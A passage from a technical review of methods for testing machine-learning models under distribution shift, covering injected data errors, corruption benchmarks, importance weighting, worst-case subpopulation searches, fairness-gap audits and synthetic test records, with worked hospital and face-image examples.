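The designs also differ in how they handle shifts already present in the real data. Shuffling removes seasonal patterns along with any unknown drift. This matters little for a fixed model that scores each record separately, but it matters more for a monitoring tool. Pullu and colleagues kept the original order, and at one position all their detectors reacted to a change that the team had not injected. They attribute it to natural variation in the table.

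### Errors in the records

Sometimes the population stays the same and the records go wrong. Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2021), in *JENGA*, describe an engineer who replaced missing ages with zero, so that a model treated those people as toddlers. Their software library, Jenga, generates errors of this sort in test data. It can:

- delete values
- swap values between columns
- multiply numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, as when a program records milliseconds instead of seconds
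- add noise to imitate measurement errors
- replace characters in text, as when a program misreads its encoding

These generators add the distribution of the recorded features given the true ones as a final factor in the factorization. Developers can therefore change the population and then damage the records.

A Jenga user chooses a column and the share of rows to damage. Jenga can pick the rows completely at random, based on values in other columns, or based on the value to be damaged. For example, incomes could go missing at random, more often among young people, or more often when the income is high. The last two patterns complicate a combined test. If young people omit their income more often and the population becomes younger, more incomes should go missing. Developers who keep the overall share of missing values at 10% implicitly assume that people of each age now answer more often.

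Schelter and colleagues tried this on a simple model that predicted high income. They removed 1%, 10%, 50% or 99% of the values of one feature at a time, and repeated each test ten times. Losing the type of employer had almost no effect, while losing marital status had the largest effect of the four features they tried. They also compared filling the gaps with a placeholder, the most common value, or a prediction from the other features, and found that no method was consistently best. The test result therefore depends on both the model and its data pipeline, so developers should repeat the test if they change how the pipeline fills gaps.

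### Keeping the test shifts out of training

The best evidence on this problem comes from image classifiers. Developers often train them on altered copies of images (augmentation) to make them more robust. The 2019 benchmark ImageNet-C tests them on photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five severities. Developers normally left those exact corruptions out of training, but that was not enough to make the test independent of the training.

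*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) found that training on shifted and overlaid copies of an image improved results on motion blur, because the overlaid copies look blurred. The researchers then trained models with 512 combinations of augmentations on a smaller image dataset with the same 15 types of corruption. For 12 of the 15, error was clearly lower when the nearest training augmentation was more like the corruption (rank correlation above 0.6). Only a small share of the training images had to resemble the corruption.

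Mintun and colleagues tested how much of the apparent robustness to ImageNet-C would carry over to different corruptions. They created 30 new corruptions, selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and matched the severities so that a model with standard training had about the same error rate on both sets. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, cut the error rate by 8.8 percentage points on the old corruptions but by only 1.1 points on the new ones. For AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, the benefit fell from 8.9 points to 5.3. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions were probably not just harder.

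The training data of more recent models can overlap with the test even when nobody plans it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that the huge collections of web images used for training already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They designed six artificial distortions that such collections are unlikely to contain, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. To check that the task was solvable, they trained one large model on these exact distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on images broken into vertical lines, while staying at about 99% on undistorted images. Someone who saw only the later scores could have mistaken the effect of this training for general robustness.

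The distortions in LAION-C are unfamiliar because they are highly artificial, so they may have little in common with what a hospital scanner or a traffic camera produces. For tests before deployment, keeping a realistic generator out of training is usually better than inventing an unrealistic one. Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions like data, with separate, dissimilar sets for development and the final test.

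The same approach would work for tables of records. Developers who train a model with randomly missing values could reserve a test in which values go missing more often for sick patients. Using a generator's results to choose between models or set a threshold also counts as tuning. Developers can reasonably train for an expected shift, but success on it then shows only that the training worked for that shift.

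### Who chooses the scenarios

Developers know where their model is weak and have a reason not to test it there. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest following every claim of fairness with the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" They want ethics teams, activists, journalists and expert witnesses to contribute tests, even if their interests conflict. A test can be a single example if one mistake would make the system unacceptable.

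Lopez-Paz and colleagues also suggest that contributors could keep their tests private and give the developers only a score, or a pass or fail. This makes it harder to train the model on the test or to find a shortcut to passing it. But developers also learn less about how to fix a failure, so Lopez-Paz and colleagues see value in revealing individual mistakes too. One compromise would be to publish some scenarios for development and reserve others for the final decision.

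Their rule that tests may contain only real examples seems to exclude simulated shifts, but it conflicts less with generators that only reweight or select real records. With these generators, an outside group could choose the shift and its severity without inventing any records, though it should have to justify its choice as the developer would.

Outsiders also need access to the model, and they may be unable to query some systems, such as a bank's lending system, an example given by Lopez-Paz and colleagues. Where outside tests are impossible, choosing details of the shift at random can remove some of the developer's discretion. Cerqueira and colleagues, for example, randomized which class or feature to alter and when the drift began, though someone still had to choose the four types of drift.

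### Combining generators

Once two generators can vary independently, developers can test them together in a factorial design, which runs every combination of their severities. Two generators at three severities each (none, moderate and severe) give nine cells. Suppose these are the losses in accuracy, in percentage points:

| | No ageing | Moderate ageing | Severe ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same testing policy** | 0 | 2 | 4 |
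| **Moderate policy change** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **Severe policy change** | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The severe policy change costs 3 points alone and severe ageing costs 4. If the effects simply added up, both together would cost 7 points, but they cost 12. The interaction is the difference:

12 − 3 − 4 = 5 points

The two moderate changes do not interact, since 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. Developers who tested one change at a time would fill only the first row and first column, and would miss the problem. If they tested only the severe combination, they would see the 12-point loss but could not explain it.

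Independent generators can still have effects that interact, sometimes through simple multiplication. If 300 of 1,000 patients are ill and a model detects 80% of them, it misses 60. If the number of ill patients rises to 500, it misses 40 more. If its true-positive rate falls to 60% instead, it misses 60 more. If both change, it misses 200, which is 140 more than at the start. The two separate increases add up to only 100, so the interaction accounts for the other 40.

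The size of an interaction also depends on the scale, meaning whether the effects of the shifts are added or multiplied. If the model in the table started with a 10% error rate, the two severe changes would multiply it by 1.3 and 1.4, for a predicted error of 18.2%. The actual error of 22% is 3.8 points above that prediction, compared with 5 points above the prediction from adding the effects. Developers should choose the scale before the test, along with the fairness measures and limits. They should also calculate interactions for each group, because two shifts may combine badly for one group and leave the overall figure almost unchanged.

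An interaction is harder to estimate than a single effect because it uses four cells: the original data, each shift alone, and both shifts together. If each cell had an independent standard error of 1 point, the interaction would have a standard error of 2 points, and an interaction of 5 points would be much less certain than it looks. The cells usually share the same records, so their errors are correlated. Developers can account for this by repeatedly resampling the original records and recalculating all four cells.

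The number of cells grows quickly. Five generators at three severities need 243 cells. Testing the original data, each generator alone and every pair takes 51, but would miss problems that require three changes at once. For small shifts, the approximation that Thams and colleagues developed includes a term for each pair:

interaction ≈ δ₁ × δ₂ × cov(loss, e₁e₂)

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the two severities, and e₁ and e₂ are the differences between the shifted variables and their expected values. Developers can estimate this term from the original records and run the full set of cells only for pairs where it is large.

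None of the three benchmarks from 2026 measures interactions in this way. Cerqueira and colleagues injected one drift per run. Solozobov ran noise and relabelling both separately and together, but the noise reached 2.0 standard deviations alone and 1.5 in the combined run, so subtracting the separate effects from the combined one would not give the interaction.

*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) argues that errors in real tables are rarely tidy or independent, and presents Savage, a system that searches for damaging combinations. It found patterns in which missing values, wrong labels and biased selection of records together made failures worse for vulnerable groups. This is a good reason to include combined scenarios, but each type of error still needs its own control. For example, a clinic that loses its records system may have more missing values and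 more wrong diagnoses at once, and testers can measure how much each contributes only if they can vary them separately.

### Setting the severities

Past changes are a reasonable starting point for setting a generator's range. In Solozobov's data, the fraud rate was 2.5% in the first window and between 3.4% and 4.0% in the others. A range of 2% to 5% would cover that history with some margin, whereas the simulated rate of 0.2% was far below it. However, six months is a short record, and even a long one contains no example of a new law or a new disease. Past figures can also combine several causes. A rise in recorded fraud may reflect both more fraud and better reporting, so attributing the whole rise to one generator would exaggerate its severity.

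Experts can supply ranges for events with no precedent, such as a planned change in testing policy, but they need to work in familiar units. In the generator of Thams and colleagues, δ = 1 raises a 5% testing rate to 12.5%, but a 95% rate only to 98%. A doctor can say whether a hospital might test 12.5% of low-risk patients, but probably has no opinion about δ. Experts may also give a sensible range for each change without considering whether the extremes could occur together. They may overlook the same possibilities as the developers, especially if they work for the same organisation.

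In a worst-case search, developers set limits and a program finds the most damaging shift within them. Thams and colleagues tried this on a model that classified gender in synthetic images of faces, with 31 settings for the frequency of traits such as baldness in different groups. In one typical search, the shift it found cut accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, lower than under any of 400 random shifts of the same size. The result depends heavily on the limit. When they raised the limit on the overall size of the shift from 2 to 8, the average loss in accuracy grew from about 4 points to 23.

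Limiting only the size of a shift may also allow implausible combinations. In a laboratory-testing simulation, Thams and colleagues found that another method, which looks for the worst-affected 20% of patients, also produces an implausible scenario in which a hospital tests only healthy people. They recommend inspecting the worst case and then adding limits, for instance on how differently the hospital can treat sick and healthy patients. They also warn that a search can create false confidence because it cannot find a kind of shift that nobody included.

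Image benchmarks often set the severity of a distortion by how much it harms performance. Mintun and colleagues matched the average error on their new corruptions to that on the old ones, and Li and colleagues adjusted each distortion until, at its highest level, people or a standard model could only guess. This is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how likely each level is in practice. Setting severity by the amount of change, on the other hand, doesn't show how harmful a shift is. In the Jenga results, removing half the values could make little difference for one feature and be damaging for another. Developers who call two shifts "moderate" should therefore say whether they mean equally common or equally harmful.

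These methods can be combined for a deployment decision. Past changes can set the moderate level, experts can set the outer limits, and a search can find the worst direction within those limits. The levels must also be close enough together to show where performance breaks down. Pullu and colleagues used only a strong and a weak setting. Their best detector caught about 80% of the altered sections of data in the strong setting and none in the weak one, so its limit lies somewhere between. They propose trying seven levels, from 0.5% to 10% of labels changed, and repeating each with different random seeds.

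## Tests that reweight real records

A shift generator can leave every record unchanged and change how much each one counts in the average. In the hospital example, some patients counted 1.46 times and others 0.54 times. Every patient and outcome is still real, and developers need to score the model only once. The main drawback is that after a large shift, a small part of the data can determine the whole result.

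### Importance weighting

Let P(v) be the probability of a record of kind v before the shift, Q(v) its probability afterwards, and ℓ(v) the model's average loss on such records. If a wrong prediction costs 1 and a right one 0, the average loss is simply the error rate. The expected loss under the shift is:

Σ Q(v) × ℓ(v) = Σ P(v) × [Q(v) ÷ P(v)] × ℓ(v)

The right-hand side is an average over the original population, except that the ratio w = Q(v) ÷ P(v) multiplies each loss. Developers can therefore estimate the loss under shift from n original records:

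estimated loss = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × ℓᵢ

This is importance weighting. A kind of record that becomes twice as common counts twice.

The ratio is often easy to calculate because the unchanged factors cancel. If only the testing policy changes, w is the new probability of the doctor's decision about that patient divided by the old probability, and nobody has to model ages, disease rates or laboratory results. Thams and colleagues point out that the calculation doesn't require access to the model. An outside auditor could run it with a file of patient attributes and the model's loss on each patient.

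Suppose a test set has 2,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a particular group. To raise the group's share from 5% to 50%, each member gets a weight of 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10 and everyone else gets a weight of 0.50 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.53. If the model's error rate is 30% in the group and 10% elsewhere, this reweighting raises the overall error rate from 11% to 20%.

### Effective sample size

That 20% is much less certain than an ordinary result from 2,000 records, since half of it now depends on 100 people. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

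effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

In the example, Σw is 2,000 and Σw² is 100 × 10² + 1,900 × 0.53², or about 10,526. The effective sample size is 4,000,000 ÷ 10,526 = 380, so the weighted average is roughly as precise as a plain average over 380 records. The cost depends heavily on the direction of the shift:

| New share of the group | Weight of each member | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
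| 1% | 0.2 | 1,935 |
| 5% (no shift) | 1 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 4 | 1,357 |
| 50% | 10 | 380 |
| 90% | 18 | 123 |

When the weights average 1, the formula equals n ÷ (1 + variance of w). The variance of the weights also sets the width of Chen and colleagues' bound for covariate shift, so a shift that loosens the bound also makes the weighted estimate noisy.

The effective sample size is only a rule of thumb because it ignores the losses. With 380 records and an error rate of 20%, the standard error would be 2.1 percentage points. In the example it is actually about 2.3, because the people with large weights are also the ones whose errors are hardest to predict. This measure also doesn't apply to results within the group. If 20 of the group's 100 members have the outcome, its true-positive rate depends on those 20 people however they are weighted, and a rate of 80% has a standard error of nearly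 9 points. Fairness results can therefore be very imprecise even when the overall effective sample size is large.

Continuous features are harder to reweight. If a feature is normally distributed and the generator shifts its mean by δ standard deviations, the effective sample size is about n × exp(−δ²). With 2,000 records, that is 736 for a shift of one standard deviation and 37 for a shift of two. For a shift of three, it is less than one, and the estimate is useless.

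Thams and colleagues saw this difference when they simulated the laboratory-testing example 1,000 times at each severity. The weighted estimates stayed close to the true loss when the testing rate changed, but became extremely variable when the mean age changed. A common remedy is to cap the largest weights. In another of their simulations, a cap at the 99th percentile made the estimates less variable but moved the typical estimate further from the true value.

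Reweighting cannot test a kind of case that is absent from the data. If P(v) is zero, the ratio is undefined, and if the sample happens to contain no such record, there is no record to weight. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) gives the example that emergency department records cannot be used to test how a model would perform in intensive care, where events occur that never occur in an emergency department. Gaps can be hard to notice. For example, a hospital may have many old patients and many patients on a new drug, but no old patients on the new drug.

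The effective sample size doesn't reveal such a gap, because its formula leaves out the missing patients. The average weight can be more informative. If a fifth of the new population consists of people with no counterpart in the data, the weights will average about 0.8 instead of 1. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 hides this shortfall, so developers should check the average before rescaling. Synthetic records can fill some gaps, but the result then also depends on how those records were made.

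### Changing the log-odds of a test order

Thams and colleagues' method consists of a formula for the shift, the weights that follow from it, an approximation that avoids the weights, and a search for the worst shift within limits. Their simplest example shows all four.

Half of the patients are ill. Doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of ill ones. The laboratory value averages −0.5 in healthy patients and 0.5 in ill ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The model's only inputs are whether a patient was tested and, if so, the value. It predicts that untested patients are healthy, since 73% of them are. For tested patients, it combines the value with the fact that a doctor ordered the test, and so predicts illness whenever the value is above −1. Its accuracy is 75%.

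Write η for the log-odds of a test, which is −1 for healthy patients and 1 for ill ones. The generator adds s to it:

new probability of a test = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−η − s)), where s = δ₀ for healthy patients and δ₀ + δ₁ for ill ones

The parameter δ₀ makes testing more or less common for everyone, while δ₁ changes it further for ill patients alone. The weight of a record is:

w = exp(s × O) × (1 + exp(η)) ÷ (1 + exp(η + s))

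Here O is 1 if the patient had a test and 0 otherwise. With δ₀ = 1 and δ₁ = 0, the testing rate rises from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for ill ones:

| Kind of patient | Share before | Weight | Share after | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, untested | 36.6% | 0.68 | 25.0% | 100% |
| Healthy, tested | 13.4% | 1.86 | 25.0% | 31% |
| Ill, untested | 13.4% | 0.44 | 6.0% | 0% |
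| Ill, tested | 36.6% | 1.20 | 44.0% | 93% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the products gives an accuracy of 73.8% after the shift, one percentage point lower than before. More of the healthy patients now have a test and get a false alarm, but more of the ill patients have a test that reveals their illness. The effective sample size is still 84% of the original because no weight is very large.

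The method works the same way for any variable whose distribution belongs to the exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution and all distributions of yes-or-no and other categorical variables. But the developers have to record the variable and estimate its probabilities. If they misjudge how often doctors test young healthy patients, the weights for those patients will be wrong.

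### Approximating the loss and searching for the worst shift

A weighted estimate can be very noisy for large shifts, and it is hard to search over when there are many parameters. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the original data by a quadratic function:

loss under shift ≈ original loss + g × δ + ½ × H × δ²

For a uniform change in testing, g is the average covariance between the loss and the test order O among patients of the same kind. H is the average covariance between the loss and (O − p)², where p is the testing rate for that kind of patient. Both come from the original, unweighted records. With several parameters, g becomes a list of slopes and H a table of curvatures. The off-diagonal entries of H are the interactions between shifts.

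In the laboratory example, the same calculation for accuracy gives 74.8 + 2.38δ − 3.69δ², in percent. It is close to the truth for moderate shifts and too pessimistic for large ones:

| δ₀ | Overall testing rate | True accuracy | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 16% | 60.9% | 55.3% |
| −1 | 31% | 69.2% | 68.7% |
| 1 | 69% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 84% | 69.2% | 64.8% |

Less testing does more harm than more testing, because the model misses every ill patient who has no test.

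To find the worst shift, the developers limit its overall size, for example by requiring that the squares of all the δs add up to no more than λ². Finding the largest value of a quadratic function within such a limit is called the trust region problem, and standard software solves it quickly and exactly. But the quadratic function only approximates the true loss, so the shift it identifies may not be the worst one for the true loss.

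Thams and colleagues show how their advice to inspect the worst case and then tighten the limits would work, in three rounds of consultation with imagined experts:

1. With almost no limits, the worst case is the implausible hospital that tests only healthy patients, and accuracy is 16%.
2. With δ₁ between −1 and 1, the worst case is a hospital that tests nobody. The model then predicts that everyone is healthy and is right half the time.
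3. With δ₁ = 0 and a fall in testing of at most 20 percentage points, accuracy is 69%. Doctors test less in general but still favour ill patients.

An expert could find the last scenario plausible. In it, the model's true-positive rate falls from 68% to 45%, because ill patients without a test go unnoticed. Accuracy may still look reassuring next to the original 75%, because the false-positive rate also falls, from 19% to 8%, which partly offsets the missed cases. If the hospital cut testing in this way for only one of two groups with equal error rates, their true-positive rates would end up 23 points apart. A search that uses accuracy alone could therefore miss the shifts that matter most for fairness.

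### The face-image experiment

The larger experiment by Thams and colleagues used the gender classifier and the 31 shift parameters described earlier. Because a generative model produced the images from a list of attributes, the researchers could draw new images from any shifted population and measure the true accuracy. They drew 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each and searched each set for the worst shift of size λ = 2. One search used the quadratic approximation, and the other tried to minimise the weighted estimate of accuracy directly.

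On average, accuracy fell from 0.912 to 0.874 under the shifts found by approximation, but only to 0.889 under those found by weighting. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96 of the 100 simulations and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for weighting.

In a typical case, the worst shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 5% to 11% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92% to 87%. These small changes suggest that the classifier relied on hair and make-up.

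The direct search also misjudged its own result. It predicted an accuracy of 0.821 for shifts under which the true accuracy was 0.889. When a program tries many sets of weights on the same 1,000 images, it tends to settle on a set that gives large weights to a few images the model happened to get wrong. The problem became severe for larger shifts, as Thams and colleagues found when they raised λ to 10:

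| Way to find the shift | Way to estimate accuracy | Estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Approximation | 0.466 | 0.648 |
| Approximation | Weighting | 0.625 | 0.648 |
| Weighting | Weighting | 0.130 | 0.596 |

Finding the shift by approximation and then evaluating it by weighting was the most reliable combination. Above λ = 6, the direct search found more damaging shifts but greatly exaggerated the damage.

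This is good evidence that the method can estimate the effect of a shift the developers have specified, but it doesn't show that real populations shift in these ways. The deployment data came from the same image generator as the training data, so the test did not cover changes such as photographs taken with a new camera.

### Worst-case subpopulations

The log-odds method requires a formula for the shift, but Subbaswamy and colleagues' method does not. The user divides the variables into those whose distribution must stay fixed, those whose distribution may change, and the rest, whose relationship to the others stays the same. The user also chooses a subpopulation size, such as 20% of the data. The method then looks for the subpopulation of that size on which the model performs worst, while keeping the fixed variables distributed as in the full data. To simulate a change in testing policy,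 for example, the user would fix the distribution of demographics and disease status and let test orders change.

This too is a form of reweighting. If the subpopulation is 20% of the data, its members get a weight of 5 and everyone else gets zero, so 2,000 records have an effective sample size of 400. The search must be restricted in how it selects people, because if it could take the records with the highest loss, a model with 80% accuracy would always have zero accuracy on its worst 20%. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore select on the expected loss, given the fixed and changeable variables. They estimate it with a second model, trained on different records from the ones it helps select.

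They tested the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, built from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered a particular laboratory test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation that made up 39% of the data also had a testing rate of 23%. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was about the same as the estimate for that subpopulation, and well within its 95% confidence interval.

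The agreement is encouraging, but it concerns one model and one pair of similar hospitals. The researchers also needed the second hospital's testing rate to know which size of shift to look at. High accuracy is easy to achieve here, because only 2.1% of the patients at the first hospital had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) argue in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* that the estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues doesn't remove bias as intended and that its proof contains important errors. Their criticism doesn't affect the definition of a worst-case subpopulation, but the confidence intervals depend on the proof, so it would be unwise to rely on their exact width.

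The objection from Thams and colleagues, that the worst case can be a hospital testing only healthy patients, holds in their laboratory example for any size below 27%. The reason is simple arithmetic. Doctors test 27% of healthy patients, so a subpopulation with 20% of the healthy patients can consist entirely of tested ones. Similarly, 27% of ill patients have no test, so the subpopulation's ill patients can all be untested. Even much larger subpopulations look odd:

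| Size of subpopulation | Healthy patients tested | Ill patients tested | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| 80% | 34% | 66% | 69% |
| 50% | 54% | 46% | 53% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 15% |

In a subpopulation that makes up 50% of the population, doctors already test healthy patients more often than ill ones. Nobody could tell this from the 50% figure alone, which sounds cautious.

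The best reply is that users can compare results across sizes instead of relying on one. Subbaswamy and colleagues plot accuracy across all sizes and describe the people in each subpopulation. In the sepsis data, smaller subpopulations had a weaker correlation between having sepsis and being tested, which suggested that the model would do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. A doctor could read the laboratory table above in the same way, accept 34% and 66% as possible, and disregard everything below that row. This answers the objection only if the description includes the variables that make the scenario absurd. That is easy with one test, but with 50 variables an impossible combination could go unnoticed.

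Li, Namkoong and Xia let the user set the highest acceptable loss instead of a size, then find the smallest size at which the worst case still meets that limit. If the laboratory model must have an accuracy of at least 70%, that size is 82%, a poor result because a small change in who gets tested would be enough to push accuracy below 70%. When users want a fixed size, they suggest basing it on a real group. In data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the data, so a size of 5% would protect any group at least that large.

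Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, similarly look for the smallest shift that pushes performance past an acceptable limit. In the laboratory example, with a uniform change and a limit of 70%, that shift would be a fall in the testing rate from 50% to about 33%. A hospital manager can judge whether such a fall might happen. Namkoong and colleagues also show that the estimate needs more data when the permitted loss of performance is large, because severe failures depend on rarer cases.

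Thams and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, which seems right. A subpopulation search can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to describe, including one that affects only people with a particular combination of attributes. In the warfarin data, for example, the dosing model's error varied across combinations of age and race in ways that were not visible from either attribute alone. Once developers know which change to worry about, a log-odds shift lets them keep the scenario realistic.

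### Searching for the worst fairness gap

The methods above search for the highest loss rather than the largest gap between groups. A model that performs equally badly for every group has a high loss but no gap. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022), for example, divides the population by group and outcome and calculates an upper limit on the loss after a bounded shift, but a low limit alone doesn't establish how performance differs between groups.

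*Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) extends the search to models that help allocate scarce resources, where a prediction error does harm only if it changes who receives something. Its search allows bounded changes in both the mix of allocation problems and the people within each problem, and measures the loss from the resulting decisions.

*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) combines reweighting records with altering them. On an artificial dataset of 200 points, reweighting alone put much of the weight on a few points near the decision boundary, while altering records alone moved many points a long way. Combining the two produced milder changes spread over more of the data.

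The 2025 audit by Ehyaei and colleagues searches for the worst fairness gap by moving records instead of reweighting them. One reason they give is that reweighting can fail when the new population contains cases the old one lacked. The general version of their audit limits the average distance the records can move. The program ranks the records by how much each would widen the gap per unit of movement, then moves the highest-ranked ones until it reaches the limit. A record from a group with 20% of the population changes that group's positive rate four times as much as a record from a group with 80% changes its own. It can therefore be worth moving four times as far, so the worst case often concentrates on the smaller group.

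Developers could also search for a fairness gap by reweighting records. Ehyaei and colleagues write the gap as the average of a score for each record. The score is the prediction divided by the group's share of records, with a positive sign for one group and a negative sign for the other. The method of Thams and colleagues accepts any quantity measured on each record, so this score could replace the loss. This would work directly only for shifts that leave the groups' shares unchanged and, for equalized odds, also leave the prevalence in each group unchanged. A change in testing policy meets both conditions.

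Suppose two groups both start with the testing rates in the laboratory example, and δ₀ can vary separately in each group from −1 to 1. In the worst case, the true-positive rate is 46.7% in one group and 82.2% in the other, a gap of 35.5 percentage points, while their accuracies differ by less than 5 points. But if the hospital always applies one policy to everyone, δ₀ has to be the same for both groups and the gap stays at zero. Before the search begins, someone who knows the hospital has to decide which of these limits is realistic.

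Sampling error is a particular problem here because a gap between two groups combines the errors of both. Ehyaei and colleagues trained one model on each of eight datasets, then measured its fairness on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 records. On some datasets, such as the home-equity credit applications, the gap varied a great deal between samples, although neither the model nor the population had changed. A search over weights would tend to find shifts where the gap is large because of sampling error, as the direct search did with the face images. Developers can guard against this by searching on one half of the test records, measuring the gap on the other half, and reporting each group's effective sample size beside the result.

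## Tests on synthetic records

When a group is small or a shift is large, the result of reweighting depends on only a few real records. Developers can instead use a generative model, a program that learns the patterns in a dataset and produces any number of new records with similar patterns, for any group or shift. How much these records reveal about real people depends on how well the model has learned the group, and small groups are the hardest to learn.

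### Generating a shifted test set

For tables of records, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, developed 3S Testing, short for synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing. It has five steps:

1. Choose the variables whose distribution will change, such as age and sex.
2. Train a conditional generator on the real test set. It learns how all the other variables, including the outcome, are distributed for people of a given age and sex.
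3. Draw ages and sexes from the new distribution. Developers can write this down themselves, for example as a normal distribution with a mean of 50, or take it from records of the new population.
4. Generate the rest of each record.
5. Score the unchanged model on the result, then repeat at other severities.

The new population therefore follows this rule:

new probability of a record = new probability of the chosen variables × old probability of the rest, given the chosen variables

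Developers create a covariate shift if they choose features as the variables to shift, and a label shift if they choose the outcome. To test a small group without any shift, they generate more synthetic records for that group.

The rule can change more than developers intend. In the hospital example, a badly chosen factorization made a new testing policy alter patients' ages. Similarly, if developers raise the average of a laboratory value, the generated patients also become older and sicker. That could represent a sicker population, but not a change in laboratory equipment. Generators that follow the causal order of the variables can simulate each case separately.

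3S Testing excludes concept shift, because the generator reproduces the old relation between features and outcome.

### Why synthetic records can beat the real ones

The generator in 3S Testing learns only from the test set, so it adds no new information about the population. Van Breugel and colleagues argue that the generator can still give a better estimate for a small group than the group's own records do, because it learns from the records of all groups.

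Suppose a test set of 2,000 people includes 25 from one group, and the model is right for 80% of that group. An estimate of this accuracy from the 25 records has a standard error of 8 percentage points. If symptoms and illness are related in the same way in every group, the generator of synthetic records can learn that relation from all 2,000 people. It needs the 25 records only to learn how the group differs in other ways, such as having a higher average age.

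The argument fails if the relation is different in the small group. With 25 examples, the generator will mostly reproduce the majority's pattern. The model under test probably learned the same pattern. It will then do well on the synthetic members of the group and badly on the real ones, so the test will overstate the model's performance most where the model is most unfair.

More synthetic records do not help, because they all contain the same systematic error. If the model's accuracy in the group is a and the generator misstates it by b, the typical error of n real records equals the generator's error when:

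n = a(1 − a) ÷ b²

If a model's accuracy is 80%, a generator that is off by 10 points is worth using only for groups of fewer than 16 people. The limit rises to 64 people if the generator is off by 5 points, and to 400 if it is off by 2. Developers cannot measure this error precisely for a small group because they lack enough real records. They can instead take a larger group, hide most of its records from the generator and see how well it recovers the full group's result. However, a large group may resemble the rest of the population more than a small one does.

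### Results for small groups

Van Breugel and colleagues tested 3S on five medical and financial datasets. For the Adult census data, they used about 2,100 records as the test set and 19,600 others as a reference for the model's true accuracy, and repeated the experiment ten times with different test sets. They generated synthetic records with CTGAN, in which one neural network produces records while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

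For groups defined by two attributes, such as young women, the synthetic estimates were off by 11.90 percentage points on average, compared with 20.29 for the real test set alone. These figures cover three types of model and exclude groups with fewer than 100 records. Even in a group of 100, sampling error moves accuracy by at most 4 points on average, so something else must account for most of the 20 points. The improvement may therefore have little to do with small samples. An average error of nearly 12 points would also be too large for most fairness audits.

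Results for single racial groups fit the argument better. In one version of the experiment, the generator learned from the model's training records, which were more numerous than the test records. These are the average errors in estimated accuracy for a logistic regression model, in percentage points:

| Share of the population | Approximate real test records | Real records | Synthetic records | Both together |
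|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1,800 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| 9% | 190 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 3% | 60 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 20 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 20 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

Synthetic records improved the estimates for the three smallest groups but worsened them for the largest. An auditor who replaced the whole test set with synthetic records would get worse estimates both for most of the population and of any gap between the majority and the 9% group.

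In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on two databases of intensive-care patients, with 32 groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. Their best generator estimated AUROC more accurately than a small real sample in 72% to 84% of groups, depending on the database and the prediction task. For predicting deaths in one database, its average error was 0.081, compared with 0.142 for the real sample. Two other generators did better than the real sample in only 44% to 72% of groups.

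However, the generators were trained on the same patients who served as the reference for true performance, whereas the small real samples shared no patients with the reference. A hospital with only a small sample would have to train its generator on that sample. The 3S experiments are a fairer test in this respect because their reference records were separate from the generators' training data.

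### From American patients to British ones

Van Breugel and colleagues trained several models to predict death among American prostate cancer patients, then used 3S to predict the models' accuracy on British patients. The two datasets had the same features, including age, tumour stage and treatment. The mean error in predicted accuracy was 2.3 percentage points for 3S and 25.8 for the ordinary American test score. The synthetic records also ranked the models correctly by accuracy.

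Resampling the American records to match the British features gave an error of 0.180. Three specialised methods had errors of 0.201 to 0.249, even though they used the British patients' complete features, but not their outcomes.

3S did not predict the British results from American data alone. The test assumed that:

- the distribution of one to four features among the British patients was known
- all other features, and the outcome, depended on those features in the same way in both countries

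Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption failed when only one feature was known. Their estimates improved as they added features. A developer preparing for a particular hospital could often obtain its patients' ages and tumour stages, but would have no such figures for a future change.

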